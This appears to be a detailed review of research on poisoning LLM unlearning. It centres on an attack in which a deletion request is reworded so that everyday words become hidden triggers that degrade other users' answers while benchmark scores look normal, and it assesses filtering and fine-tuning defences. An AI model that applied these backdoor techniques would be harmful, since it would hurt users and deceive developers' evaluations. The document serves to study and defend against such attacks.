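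Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU questions before it was trained on them and 0.98 afterwards, so a model that has never seen the data doesn't score zero. If unlearning brings the score close to zero, the model is avoiding even the phrasing that a model that never saw the data would produce. Maini and colleagues also used a stricter test, which statistically compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on the forget set. They concluded that none of the four methods they tried unlearned effectively.

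The forget score is the ROUGE-L recall on the forget set, where lower is better. Clean utility is the average on the other three TOFU test sets, where higher is better.

### How an ordinary word becomes a signal

The attack depends on what a model learns when it appears to forget. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) examined this by dividing the TOFU authors into a set to forget, a set to retain and a set the model had never seen. If unlearning had erased the first set, the model should have treated those authors like the ones it had never seen. Before unlearning, the model's internal representations of all three sets looked similar. After gradient difference or NPO, its representations of the forgotten authors were grouped together, far from both other sets, which shows that the model had learned to recognise those authors.

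They then combined a question about one of the forgotten books, "Watermelon on the Moon", with one about the location of the Eiffel Tower. The model could answer the Eiffel Tower question when it was asked alone, but did much worse on such questions when the forgotten book appeared in the same prompt. The representation of the whole prompt had moved towards the region of the forgotten data, so the book's title made the model respond as if it knew nothing about anything in the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) likewise reports that unlearning methods suppress a model's output while its internal representations keep the knowledge.

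In a second paper, *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, most of the same researchers asked whether ordinary words could also become such a signal (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They consider a forget set containing the sentence "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". Ideally, the model would forget the fact and still respond normally to "the author" in other sentences. But reverse training lowers the probability of each word in the sentence, given the words before it.

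| Word that training makes less likely | Text before it | What the prediction can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Watermelon | The author of | Ordinary words only |
| born | The author of Watermelon on the Moon was | The title, but also "author" and "was" |
| 1988 | The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in | The title and several ordinary words |

When the model predicts "Watermelon", the preceding text is only "The author of", so training on that word can only change what the model does after that phrase. When it predicts "born", the title is available, but "born" is a natural continuation of any sentence about an author. Nothing in the loss restricts the change to sentences that contain the title. Even at "1988", the only word that states the fact, the model predicts from activations that combine the title with the surrounding words.

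The same thing happens with questions and answers. Training on TOFU normally computes the loss on the answer alone, but the model predicts every word of the answer from the whole question, so each ordinary word in the question can become part of the signal. This also applies to IDK, because the model has to learn from the question when to refuse.

The retain loss should correct such mistakes by training the model to answer normally, but it can only do so for words in the retain set. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 100 questions in both the forget and retain sets, and training draws equally from them. The word then does not predict whether the model should answer. If an attacker rewrites the forget set so that 40 of every 100 questions contain the word, the model is trained to suppress its answers to 40 of every 41 questions with that word. The names of books and authors are still better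 predictors, but the objective does not train the model to ignore the word.

In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) found separate evidence that unlearning affects ordinary words even when nobody has tampered with the request. In a TOFU test where the model had to forget 5% of the data, NPO cut its utility score from 0.76 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-4 mark the words that carried the unwanted information and applied the forget loss only to those words. The utility score still fell by 74%, and the model became worse at predicting the unmarked words, although training no longer targeted them. Choosing which words to suppress is therefore not enough to protect the others, because suppressing one word changes how the model responds to the words around it.

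Honest deletion requests can also cause damage that standard benchmarks don't reveal. Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, built a system that looks for questions an unlearned model can no longer answer. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of the test questions, although the original model could answer them. The system searched for likely failures, so this isn't the failure rate an ordinary user would see.

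### What a poisoned request did to TOFU models

Ren and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack. The requester asks the developer to delete real training data but rewords part of it so that chosen everyday words appear more often. The reworded text still reads naturally and states the same facts. The requester wants the model, after unlearning, to respond as if it lacks the information when another user's question happens to contain those words.

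This is a backdoor by the usual definition, but an unusual one because innocent users trigger it unknowingly. Ren and colleagues measured the damage by testing the model on questions that contain the exploited words. They call the result benign-trigger utility, which is labelled common-word utility in the table below. The table compares an honest request to forget 10% of TOFU with a poisoned one, and each result is an average over five runs.

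| Model and method | Forget score, honest → poisoned | Clean utility, honest → poisoned | Common-word utility, honest → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient difference | 0.005 → 0.008 | 0.702 → 0.752 | 0.683 → 0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | 0.199 → 0.225 | 0.734 → 0.765 | 0.732 → 0.217 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IDK | 0.023 → 0.029 | 0.549 → 0.574 | 0.496 → 0.164 |
| Mistral 7B, gradient difference | 0.000 → 0.002 | 0.426 → 0.378 | 0.405 → 0.056 |
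| Mistral 7B, NPO | 0.027 → 0.068 | 0.573 → 0.584 | 0.556 → 0.012 |
| Mistral 7B, IDK | 0.025 → 0.027 | 0.499 → 0.515 | 0.437 → 0.192 |

The poisoned request cut common-word utility by 56% to 98%, while clean utility never changed by more than 0.05. The forget score changed by less than 0.01 in four of the six cases and rose only slightly in the other two. A developer who ran the standard benchmark would conclude that the deletion had worked.

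The damage extended to knowledge unrelated to the deleted authors. With gradient difference, Llama's score on world facts fell from 0.715 to 0.136 when the questions contained the exploited words. Unlearning without poisoning had already lowered Llama's clean utility, which was 0.940 before any unlearning. A developer would expect some loss from unlearning and might not look for a second cause.

The severity of the attack varied a lot between runs for Llama with gradient difference. The standard deviation of common-word utility after the attack was 0.188, larger than the average of 0.160. But even a run one standard deviation above the average would score about 0.35, roughly half the score after an honest request. For Mistral with NPO, the standard deviation was only 0.018, so the attack almost completely disabled the model every time.

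Mistral's lower score under NPO is weak evidence that its model family is more vulnerable, because the same training settings made Mistral forget more thoroughly than Llama even when the request wasn't poisoned (forget scores of 0.027 for Mistral and 0.199 for Llama). Stronger unlearning may also strengthen the unwanted signal. The poisoned request did less harm when Llama had less data to forget. With NPO and 5% of TOFU, it reduced common-word utility from 0.741 to 0.552, a much smaller drop than at 10%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the larger forget set does more harm because it involves more training steps.

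Stopping training early would probably not help, because Ren and colleagues found that the forget score and common-word utility began to fall at about the same time, between steps 10 and 20.

IDK can hide knowledge without removing it. A score based on the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, whatever text it writes, shows this. For Llama with IDK at 10%, the score on questions with the exploited words was 0.594 after an honest request and 0.561 after a poisoned one, although ROUGE-L recall on those questions fell by two thirds. With gradient difference and NPO, the probability score fell much further, to 0.291 and 0.215.

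The attack also worked when the developer trained only a small LoRA correction. With gradient difference, common-word utility fell from 0.737 to 0.093, but clean utility also fell, from 0.728 to 0.546, which a careful developer might notice. With NPO and IDK, common-word utility fell to 0.345 and 0.379, and clean utility changed by less than 0.03.

The effect was weaker on RWKU. Each experiment removed knowledge of one celebrity, used text about a second as the retain set and tested the model's knowledge of a third. The forget sets were plain text, so Ren and colleagues left out IDK. The poisoned requests cut common-word utility by 15% to 32% on Llama and by 27% to 51% on Mistral. Gradient difference was more vulnerable than NPO on both models. RWKU is closer than TOFU to most real deletion requests because the models had learned about the celebrities in pre-training, whereas TOFU implants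 its facts just before the test.

### Who may be hostile

In these experiments, the attacker is the person requesting deletion, who writes the whole forget set but does not control the unlearning algorithm. Writing the whole set puts them in a stronger position than someone who slips examples into a large fine-tuning dataset. Real developers might combine requests from many people, which would reduce each requester's share of the set.

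A developer can't easily tell a poisoned deletion request from a genuine one. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that requests are hard to verify without the original training data. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) adds that inspecting the submitted text may not rule out a hidden attack. Honest requesters may also submit incomplete or reworded text. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) reports that unlearning still works well on such text, and warns that attackers could exploit this tolerance.

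Repeated requests make the cause of any damage harder to trace. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), each round of unlearning often reduces a model's utility by more than 3%, and users are likely to submit far more than 20 requests. At 3% per round, the model would keep about 54% of its original utility after 20 rounds, a decline large enough that one hostile request could go unnoticed.

Someone who contributes training data can plan the poisoned examples and a later deletion request together. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites work on backdoors that survive deletion in models that don't generate text. The party running the unlearning can also poison the process directly. The same paper shows that the resulting model can pass deletion tests yet recover the forgotten knowledge when it receives a trigger.

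Ren and colleagues assume that a developer who distrusts the requester can filter the submitted data before unlearning or fine-tune the model on clean data afterwards, and they tested both defences.

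## A test of both defences on poisoned deletion requests

Ren and colleagues filtered poisoned deletion requests before unlearning in one test, and fine-tuned the unlearned model on clean data in another. Filtering left most of the damage on both Llama and Mistral. Fine-tuning repaired much of the damage on Llama but only about a third on Mistral, and afterwards both models reproduced more of the text they were supposed to forget. These results are averages across unlearning methods, which differed widely, and the experiment lacked controls that would show what caused the gains.

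### The set-up

The models were again Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Ren and colleagues don't state how much of TOFU the models had to forget in this comparison, but some of the figures exactly match those from their 10% experiments. The forget set therefore held 400 questions with answers, and the attacker had reworded about a third of the questions.

To test the filter, they dropped a third of the forget set by high-loss removal and ran the unlearning on the rest. To test continued fine-tuning, they ran the unlearning on the whole poisoned request and then trained the model on another synthetic dataset of invented books and authors. They tested each defence with gradient difference, NPO and IDK, and averaged the three results.

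The averages in the table come from the May 2025 preprint of the paper, which was later published at the NeurIPS conference. Ren and colleagues report the undefended results separately for each unlearning method, so the first two rows for each model are averages calculated from those results.

| Model | Request and defence | Forget score | Clean utility | Common-word utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
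| Llama | Honest, no defence | 0.076 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
| Llama | Poisoned, no defence | 0.087 | 0.697 | 0.180 |
| Llama | Poisoned, filter | 0.124 | 0.676 | 0.336 |
| Llama | Poisoned, continued fine-tuning | 0.343 | 0.776 | 0.537 |
| Mistral | Honest, no defence | 0.017 | 0.499 | 0.466 |
| Mistral | Poisoned, no defence | 0.032 | 0.492 | 0.087 |
| Mistral | Poisoned, filter | 0.072 | 0.508 | 0.181 |
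| Mistral | Poisoned, continued fine-tuning | 0.304 | 0.553 | 0.213 |

### How much each defence recovered

Llama and Mistral had different scores before the attack and lost different amounts to it, so their final scores are hard to compare directly. A fairer measure is the share of the lost common-word utility that a defence won back. Ren and colleagues don't calculate this, but it follows from their figures:

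share recovered = (score with defence − poisoned score) / (honest score − poisoned score)

On Llama, continued fine-tuning recovered (0.537 − 0.180) / (0.637 − 0.180), or about 78%. On Mistral, it recovered (0.213 − 0.087) / (0.466 − 0.087), or about 33%. The filter recovered about 34% on Llama and 25% on Mistral.

The same kind of calculation shows how much continued fine-tuning reversed the drop in the forget score. Before unlearning, Llama scored 0.992 on the forget set and Mistral 0.998.

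Llama: (0.343 − 0.087) / (0.992 − 0.087) = 28%

Mistral: (0.304 − 0.032) / (0.998 − 0.032) = 28%

If the forget score measured only deleted content, the defence would have restored about 28% of that content on both models. On Mistral, that would be nearly as large as the share of lost utility that the defence restored.

Ren and colleagues compare Mistral's forget score of 0.304 with its common-word utility of 0.213, and conclude that the model lost its unlearning more readily than its response to the exploited words. But the two scores come from different questions and have different ceilings. Even before unlearning, Mistral scored only 0.658 on questions with the exploited words. As shares, the two recoveries are similar, with the recovery in utility slightly larger.

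They also argue that continued fine-tuning costs too much to be practical, but they don't report what it cost. The unlearning itself took ten epochs of fine-tuning, so a developer who can afford that could probably afford a second run of similar length.

### Results by unlearning method

The next table gives the common-word utility for each unlearning method, along with the change in the forget score from continued fine-tuning.

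| Model and method | Honest, no defence | Poisoned, no defence | Poisoned, filter | Poisoned, continued fine-tuning | Forget score, before → after continued fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.308 | 0.658 | 0.008 → 0.358 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.418 | 0.221 | 0.225 → 0.310 |
| Llama, IDK | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.282 | 0.731 | 0.029 → 0.362 |
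| Mistral, gradient difference | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.224 | 0.192 | 0.002 → 0.323 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.118 | 0.002 | 0.068 → 0.368 |
| Mistral, IDK | 0.437 | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.444 | 0.027 → 0.220 |

On Llama, continued fine-tuning repaired almost all the damage after gradient difference and more than repaired it after IDK. After NPO it had almost no effect, with common-word utility moving from 0.217 to 0.221. It also failed after NPO on Mistral, where the model scored 0.566 on ordinary questions, about the same as after an honest request, but 0.002 when the questions contained the exploited words.

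The average of 78% for Llama is therefore not typical of any of the three methods. It is also raised by IDK, where common-word utility rose well above its level after an honest request. IDK had made the model refuse too many questions even without an attack, and further training on questions with real answers seems to have reversed that too. Capping IDK's recovery at 100% lowers Llama's average from 78% to 61% and leaves Mistral's at 33%.

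Ren and colleagues didn't include the natural control, a model that receives an honest request and then the same continued fine-tuning. Without it, they can't rule out that part of the apparent recovery may just be a general improvement in answering questions, since clean utility also rose on both models.

One way to allow for this is to compare each model's score on ordinary questions with its score on questions containing the exploited words. After an honest request, the gap averaged 0.02 on Llama and 0.03 on Mistral. After a poisoned request, it averaged 0.52 on Llama and 0.41 on Mistral. Continued fine-tuning reduced it to 0.24 on Llama but only to 0.34 on Mistral, where the filter did about as well (0.33). By this measure, continued fine-tuning undid roughly 56% of the attack's effect on Llama and 18% on Mistral.

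The breakdown also weakens the case for a difference between model families. On both models, NPO stayed broken and IDK recovered fully. Most of the remaining gap comes from gradient difference, where continued fine-tuning recovered 95% of the lost utility on Llama and 39% on Mistral. The attack had left Mistral with a lower score before the fine-tuning, so the planted behaviour may have been stronger there. Ren and colleagues report variation between runs for the undefended attack but not for either defence, so it isn't clear how much of the gap would remain if the experiment were repeated.

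### Whether the deleted facts returned

A model that never saw the deleted authors wouldn't score zero on ROUGE-L recall, so forget scores of 0.343 and 0.304 may be a less serious failure than they look beside the near-zero scores that some of the models had before continued fine-tuning. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on TOFU without the 10% of authors to be forgotten, and it scored 0.39 on questions about them. In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) did the same with two smaller models and measured 0.386 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.405 for Qwen3 4B.

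After continued fine-tuning, both models that Ren and colleagues tested still scored lower than expected for a model with no knowledge of the authors. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the retrained model's score as the target for this reason, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) treats scores far below it as a sign that most of the answers are nonsense. On that view, some of the models had forgotten too much before continued fine-tuning, and their scores may have risen afterwards partly because they were writing normal sentences about authors again. The clean dataset would have encouraged this, because it also consisted of invented books and authors.

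A forget score below 0.39 doesn't prove that the facts stayed deleted, though, because a model that has recovered many of them can score about the same as one that makes up plausible answers. Rezaei and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each answer with the true one, several false ones and the answer of a model that had never seen the author, and pick the closest match. Two unlearned versions of Llama had almost the same ROUGE-L recall, 0.40 and 0.41, but GPT-4o matched the first version's answers to the true ones on 18% of questions and the second version's on 54%.

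IDK gives more reason for concern. After the poisoned request and before any continued fine-tuning, Llama still gave the correct answers to the forgotten questions an average probability per token of 0.558, and Mistral gave them 0.679. With gradient difference and NPO, the figure was at most 0.052. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in a model they had trained to refuse questions about the forgotten authors, which had a low ROUGE score but gave the correct answers a probability of 0.79. In these cases, further training could bring the facts back just by ending the refusals.

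Ren and colleagues calculated such probabilities for the attack and for their own modified unlearning method, but didn't report them for the filter or for continued fine-tuning. Reporting them, or checking whether the names and dates in the answers were correct, would make it much clearer whether the 28% was deleted content or just familiar wording.

### What the filter's gain may be due to

The filter raised common-word utility from 0.180 to 0.336 on Llama and from 0.087 to 0.181 on Mistral. Ren and colleagues rightly conclude that it failed to prevent the damage. Even this small gain may have little to do with detecting poison, because the filter dropped a third of the examples, and a smaller forget set weakens the attack.

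A control that removed a third of the examples at random would show how much of the gain came from the smaller forget set alone. The paper doesn't include one, but its experiments with 5% of TOFU allow a rough estimate. With 200 examples to forget, the same share of them reworded and no defence, common-word utility averaged 0.381 on Llama and 0.206 on Mistral. With 400, it averaged 0.180 and 0.087. The filter left about 267 examples. Linear interpolation gives an expected score at that size, without any detection, of 0.31 for Llama and 0.17 for Mistral. By this estimate, the smaller forget set accounts for about 85% of the filter's gain on both models.

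The estimate is crude because it uses only two sizes and assumes that the effect changes evenly between them. It fits NPO and IDK reasonably well, though on Mistral the filter did slightly worse with NPO than expected from the smaller size alone. With gradient difference, the filter did better than predicted, scoring 0.308 on Llama (predicted 0.21) and 0.224 on Mistral (predicted 0.14). The filter may have detected some of the poisoned requests, but chance could also explain the better scores, because the undefended results for gradient difference had standard deviations of up to 0.27.

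Ren and colleagues knew which questions had been reworded, so they could have settled the matter by counting how many of those the filter removed. They report only the final scores. They also set the filter to drop the same share of examples as the attacker had reworded, which a real developer would have to guess.

Filtering also made the deletion less thorough in some cases. With NPO, the forget score rose from 0.225 to 0.312 on Llama and from 0.068 to 0.136 on Mistral. With gradient difference, the score hardly changed. Training a model to forget some of TOFU's questions about an author may also suppress its answers to the others, so filtering might weaken the deletion more when a request is made up of unrelated facts.

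### How far the results apply

The clean dataset closely resembled the deleted data, which could have raised both the forget score and the utility score on the invented authors that the model was meant to remember. General instruction data might have raised both scores less. The exploited words are common in everyday writing, so clean data is far more likely to contain them than the rare triggers used in most backdoor research. Training on normal answers to questions that contain them should directly weaken the planted behaviour. Ren and colleagues don't report how often the words appeared in their clean dataset. If they were rare, a developer could try a dataset with more varied wording before giving up on the defence.

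They also don't report the size of that dataset, the learning rate or the number of training steps. With longer training, the common-word utility after NPO might have recovered, or the forget score might have risen further. Results from a single stopping point can't show whether some amount of training would have repaired the model without undoing the deletion.

Ren and colleagues tested the defences on two models from 2024 and against only one attack. They ran the comparison on TOFU and didn't repeat it on RWKU, which is closer to most real deletion requests. The only filter they tried used the loss, which had already missed most of the poison when Pathmanathan and colleagues used it on preference data. A filter that examined wording or gradients might catch tampering that the loss misses.

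## Why filters miss poisoned deletion requests

Even a filter that examines wording or gradients might do little better than one that removes high-loss examples, because deletion requests differ from training sets in ways that would hinder most filters. Experiments have shown some of these difficulties, partly on image classifiers, while others are only inferred.

### No normal data to compare with

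An anomaly filter relies on most of the data being clean, so that poisoned examples stand out. A fine-tuning dataset often combines thousands of examples from many contributors, but a forget set may hold 20 records about one person, all submitted by the same requester. If that requester is hostile, most of the records may not be clean, and the poisoned ones may not stand out.

A small forget set also limits what a filter can calculate. The DUP detector, for example, needs the inverse of a covariance matrix of clean activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer represents a token with 4,096 activations, so the matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. An estimate from 400 examples, the size of a 10% TOFU forget set, has a rank of at most 399, so it has no inverse. A developer would have to simplify the formula or estimate the matrix from other text.

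General text is a poor reference for filtering deletion requests, because people ask developers to delete private details, copyrighted passages and other unusual material. Earlier deletion requests would be a better reference if the developer had enough honest ones. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes comparing new requests with earlier ones as a standard measure, but the comparison is meant to find duplicates.

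The claim that filters fail because the reference data is missing is an inference. No one appears to have published an experiment that varies the reference data while keeping the poisoned request the same.

### What loss measures in a forget set

A high loss can mean that a training example contradicts the rest of the training set, whereas a low loss on an example in a forget set means that the model has memorised the text, which is often why someone wants it deleted. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the NEEDLE group) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on TOFU. The model then assigned an average probability of about 0.995 per token to the answers it had learned, which corresponds to a loss of only 0.005.

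The attack by Ren and colleagues barely raises this loss. The tokens they inserted made up only 2.13% of the text and were all in the questions, whereas the loss on TOFU normally covers only the answers. They argue that such natural edits shift the data too little for a standard detector to flag.

They didn't measure that shift, but another of their results supports the argument. Before any unlearning, they tested both models on questions about the invented authors to be retained, with and without the exploited words. The words lowered ROUGE-L recall only from 0.992 to 0.977 on Llama and from 0.999 to 0.993 on Mistral, so the models still recognised almost all the questions.

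High-loss removal ranks examples by loss, however, so even a tiny increase could expose the reworded ones if it were consistent. Ordinary variation between answers may hide the increase, since an unusual name is harder to predict than a common one. The losses of individual examples would show whether it does, but the paper doesn't report them. Dropping low-loss examples instead would discard the memorised text that most needs deleting.

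### Honest requests can look abnormal

People who ask for a deletion usually can't see what the model has learned. They may submit fragments, describe the material in their own words or include facts the model never saw.

*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* hid random tokens in texts about hazardous knowledge, then used the texts to make Zephyr-7B forget that knowledge. Unlearning worked about as well as with the full texts until roughly 30% of the tokens were missing. It also worked on texts that a language model had rewritten. Removing 30% of the tokens is a much larger change than the 2.13% in the attack, so a filter that rejected requests for differing from the training text would reject these honest requests before the poisoned ones.

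Kim and colleagues examined deletion requests that include facts the model never learned. They chose 20 of TOFU's 200 invented authors and divided 15 questions about each into three groups of five. The model learned two of the groups, along with all the questions about the other 180 authors. One request covered a single learned group. A second request added the five questions per author that the model had never seen. They ran 60 steps of reverse training on each request, without a retain loss. The table gives the average probability of the correct answers.

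| Questions | Before unlearning | After requesting known facts | After requesting known and never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

Neither deletion request contained anything malicious, but the one that included facts the model had never learned did much more damage to its other knowledge and barely improved the deletion. The damage was smaller in the answers the model wrote, where ROUGE-L recall for the other invented authors was 0.609 after the request with those facts and 0.640 after the one without them.

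The longer request had twice as many questions, and the experiment had no control that added the same number of questions about known facts. The gradients suggest that length wasn't the main cause. The inner product of two gradients indicates how training on one set of examples affects the loss on another, as in the earlier calculation for backdoors. Throughout training, the inner product with the gradient for the other invented authors was much larger for the never-learned facts than for the known ones, so the never-learned facts should account for most of the damage. Kim and colleagues explain that the model has no specific memory of a never-learned fact, so the update damages knowledge that other answers also use.

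In earlier work on repeated unlearning, answers to which a model already assigned a low probability still produced large gradients. This happens because the signal in reverse training is 1 − p for a token with probability p. A memorised token with a probability of 0.995 gives a signal of 0.005, while an unfamiliar token with a probability of 0.1 gives a signal of 0.9, which is 180 times as strong.

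Kim and colleagues also compared three automatic ways of writing a forget set for TOFU. In the resulting sets, 91%, 68% and 54% of the requested facts were outside the data the model had learned. Unlearning these sets raised the loss on retained data, initially 0.45, by 3.53, 0.31 and 0.11 respectively. The sets also differed in other ways, so unknown facts may not fully explain why the increases differed.

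These results imply that a filter looking for high loss or large gradients would tend to flag an honest person's mistaken facts before an attacker's lightly reworded, well-memorised ones. This is an inference, because nobody ran such a filter on these requests. Dropping facts the model never learned would do no harm and might protect the model. But facts it learned in different words can also have a high loss, so the filter could drop those too, even though the model still needs to forget them.

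Legitimate deletion requests can cause the same damage as the attack. According to *FIT to Forget*, requests from different people often overlap, and unlearning them one after another can suppress common words instead of the specific knowledge that should be removed.

### Harm without a suspicious example

Even a filter that recognised every altered example in a deletion request would miss an attack that requests the deletion of only unaltered data. Arazzi, Nocera and P. (2025) demonstrated such an attack on image classifiers in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*. They altered about 5% of the training images, spread over several classes so that their effects partly cancelled out. The resulting backdoor worked only 27% to 28% of the time. They then requested the deletion of legitimate, unaltered images, which removed part of what had been suppressing the backdoor. Its success rate rose to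 between 48% and 94% across four datasets and five unlearning methods.

Arazzi and colleagues argue that a filter on the forget set would find nothing wrong with such a request. This follows from the design of the attack, but they tested only defences meant for the training stage, the most effective of which still left attack success rates of 57% to 71%. A developer could stop the attack by finding the altered images before training. *From Anchors to Supervision* cites this work when warning that an audit of the forget set may not be enough, so the evidence for that warning comes from images.

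No one appears to have published a demonstration of this two-stage attack on a language model that generates text. But Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can do harm just by choosing which genuine examples to have deleted, without planting anything first. They estimated which training examples, if deleted, would push a model towards wrong answers on 20 chosen inputs. They count an attack as successful only if the final answer is wrong and another model rates the reasoning as consistent with that answer. They report that the method reliably changed both the answers and the reasoning of reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

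This is evidence of targeted errors rather than general damage. The strongest form of the attack also requires full knowledge of the model and its training data. An attacker without that knowledge picks examples from a similar dataset, and a developer could check these against the real training data and reject any that weren't in it. Chen and colleagues also found that requests with altered text generally worked better than requests with only genuine examples, so forcing attackers to use genuine data would still make the attack harder.

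### What a false alarm costs

If a filter wrongly drops a training example, the model usually has many similar ones to learn from, but wrongly dropping a record from a deletion request may leave that person's data in the model.

Unlearning the records that remain in a deletion request doesn't necessarily make the model forget the ones left out. When Kim and colleagues requested deletion of only known facts, the probability of the requested answers fell to 0.312. The facts left out of the request stayed at 0.624, close to the 0.658 for unrelated authors. More aggressive unlearning can suppress the omitted facts too, as gradient difference did when Ren and colleagues filtered the forget set.

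Suppose 1,000 people each submit 20 records, and 10 of these people are attackers. A filter with a 2% false-positive rate drops 396 of the 19,800 honest records. A training set of that size would hardly suffer from losing them. But if the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 records from an honest person pass the filter is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About 33% of the honest requesters, or 329 people, would therefore have an incomplete deletion. To keep that share below 1%, the false-positive rate would have to fall 40-fold, to about 0.05%. A filter that always drops a fixed share does even worse. If it drops a third of a wholly honest request for 400 deletions, it leaves 133 of them undone.

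Even when a filter correctly flags the attack's reworded questions, they still refer to real training data, which the developer may have a legal duty to delete. Dropping the questions keeps the exploited words out of the unlearning but may leave the facts in the model. The developer could avoid this by reviewing the flagged records or replacing them with the original text.

Duplicate filters involve a similar trade-off. *FIT to Forget* warns that a strict filter may reject content the model should forget, while a lenient one lets damage from overlapping requests build up. The filter it proposes has a second stage that can still accept a passage for deletion even if it closely resembles an earlier request.

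### Checking where a request comes from

A developer could check a request's origin instead of looking for anomalies in it. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) surveys proposed defences, including confirming that the requested data was in the training set and monitoring the model for anomalies during unlearning.

The most direct test of such checks is in *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) by Huang, Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one that planted second backdoors as a defence. Their attack submits slightly altered training images for deletion, and in the worst case it cut an image classifier's accuracy to 0.4%. They tested six ways of comparing a submitted image with the stored data. Four used hashes (short fingerprints of an image), one used a learned measure of similarity and one compared pixels directly. To imitate honest requests,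 they compressed the original images, which lost some detail.

Researchers measured how well each check separated malicious images from honest copies, where a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. When the attacker could change the images freely, most checks scored above 0.7. When the attacker kept the changes small, scores often fell well below 0.5, because the malicious images were closer to the originals than the honest copies were. Any cutoff loose enough to accept the honest copies would also accept most of these malicious images.

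Replacing each submitted image with the closest stored original keeps an attacker's alterations out of unlearning, but the attacker can still choose which originals to delete. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of 10 genuine training images. Unlearning the most harmful set raised the error rate on the remaining data to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal set. An honest request could do the same damage by chance, but this is very unlikely.

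The same substitution should undo the rewording that Ren and colleagues used, because it would put the original questions in the forget set. No published work appears to have tested this on language models. The substitution would also be harder with ordinary text than with TOFU, since the same fact may appear in many documents and people may describe it without quoting any of them.

Some companies that carry out unlearning cannot search the training data because they do not have it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, consider a company that hosts another developer's classifier and holds only test data. It can check whether a submitted example looks normal and whether its label matches the model's prediction, but an attacker can design requests to pass both checks. Testing the model to see whether it trained on a text is no substitute for searching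 the data. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that such tests perform close to chance on language models' pre-training data.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic system in which contributors commit to their datasets before training and later request deletions by giving the records' positions. They can't reword a record when they request its deletion, because the request contains no new text. The system suits known contributors better than private people whose details someone else posted online. It also doesn't prevent a contributor from supplying poisoned data at the start or choosing genuine records whose deletion does harm.

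Verifying the requester's identity would keep out people with no right to make a request. But Hu and colleagues point out that an authorised user may be malicious or have a compromised account.

### Defences that still need testing

Limits on how much one person can delete might weaken an attack, but no published study appears to have tested them. The attack did less harm on TOFU when the forget set was smaller, but on RWKU it still worked with requests about a single celebrity. A limit low enough to stop such requests could prevent honest people from deleting all their data, and an attacker could get round it by using several accounts.

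Combining requests from many people would dilute the words an attacker exploits. Suppose an attacker submits 400 questions, a third of which contain a certain word, and the developer adds 3,600 honest questions, 1% of which contain it. The share of questions containing the word then falls from 33% to about 4%. This may not be enough, because backdoors planted during fine-tuning often depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share. Whether the same is true of unlearning is an open question.

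Filters based on activations or gradients also appear untested on forget sets. The high share of poison could help them. The earlier variance calculation for spectral signatures implies that poisoned examples must lie about 4.6 units from the rest to stand out when they make up 5% of the data, but only about 2.1 units when they make up a third. GradSentry might work poorly because its score depends on the model's errors in predicting the answer, and a model makes almost none on an answer it has memorised. Computing the gradients with a model that never learned the data would avoid this problem, but the rewording affects only the questions, so the answers might still reveal little about which requests are poisoned.

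A simpler check would compare how often everyday words appear across the whole request with how often they appear in the retain set. It might catch a word that appears in a third of the questions, even if each question looks normal. An attacker could respond by spreading the changes over more words, and the check might also flag honest requests written from a template, since they repeat words too.

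A developer could also reword every request before unlearning, without trying to detect poison. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* suggests that unlearning would still work, but its experiments covered natural variation in the text, not attacks. Shortening the requests could remove some of the words that an attack exploits, provided the rewriting model didn't add repeated phrases of its own.

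## Why further fine-tuning brings back deleted knowledge

If a developer fails to detect a poisoned deletion request, the resulting model suppresses both the facts it was meant to forget and its answers to other people's questions that contain the exploited words. Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken both suppressions, and nothing in that data distinguishes the intended deletion from the damage. Researchers call the return of supposedly unlearned knowledge relearning. It can happen even when the new data is unrelated to the deleted facts, because unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it.

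### Two suppressions that fade together

A simple model shows when a repair can work. Suppose the poisoned request moved the weights in two independent directions, one responsible for the deletion and the other for the damage. Clean fine-tuning pulls the weights back along any direction that affects the model's outputs on the clean data. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, derive an approximate formula for how much of such a change survives. They studied knowledge-graph embeddings, which store facts as links between entities and are much simpler than language models. The formula assumes that outputs change in proportion to the weights, which is only roughly true of either. It amounts to

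surviving share = 1 / (1 + η × T × λ)

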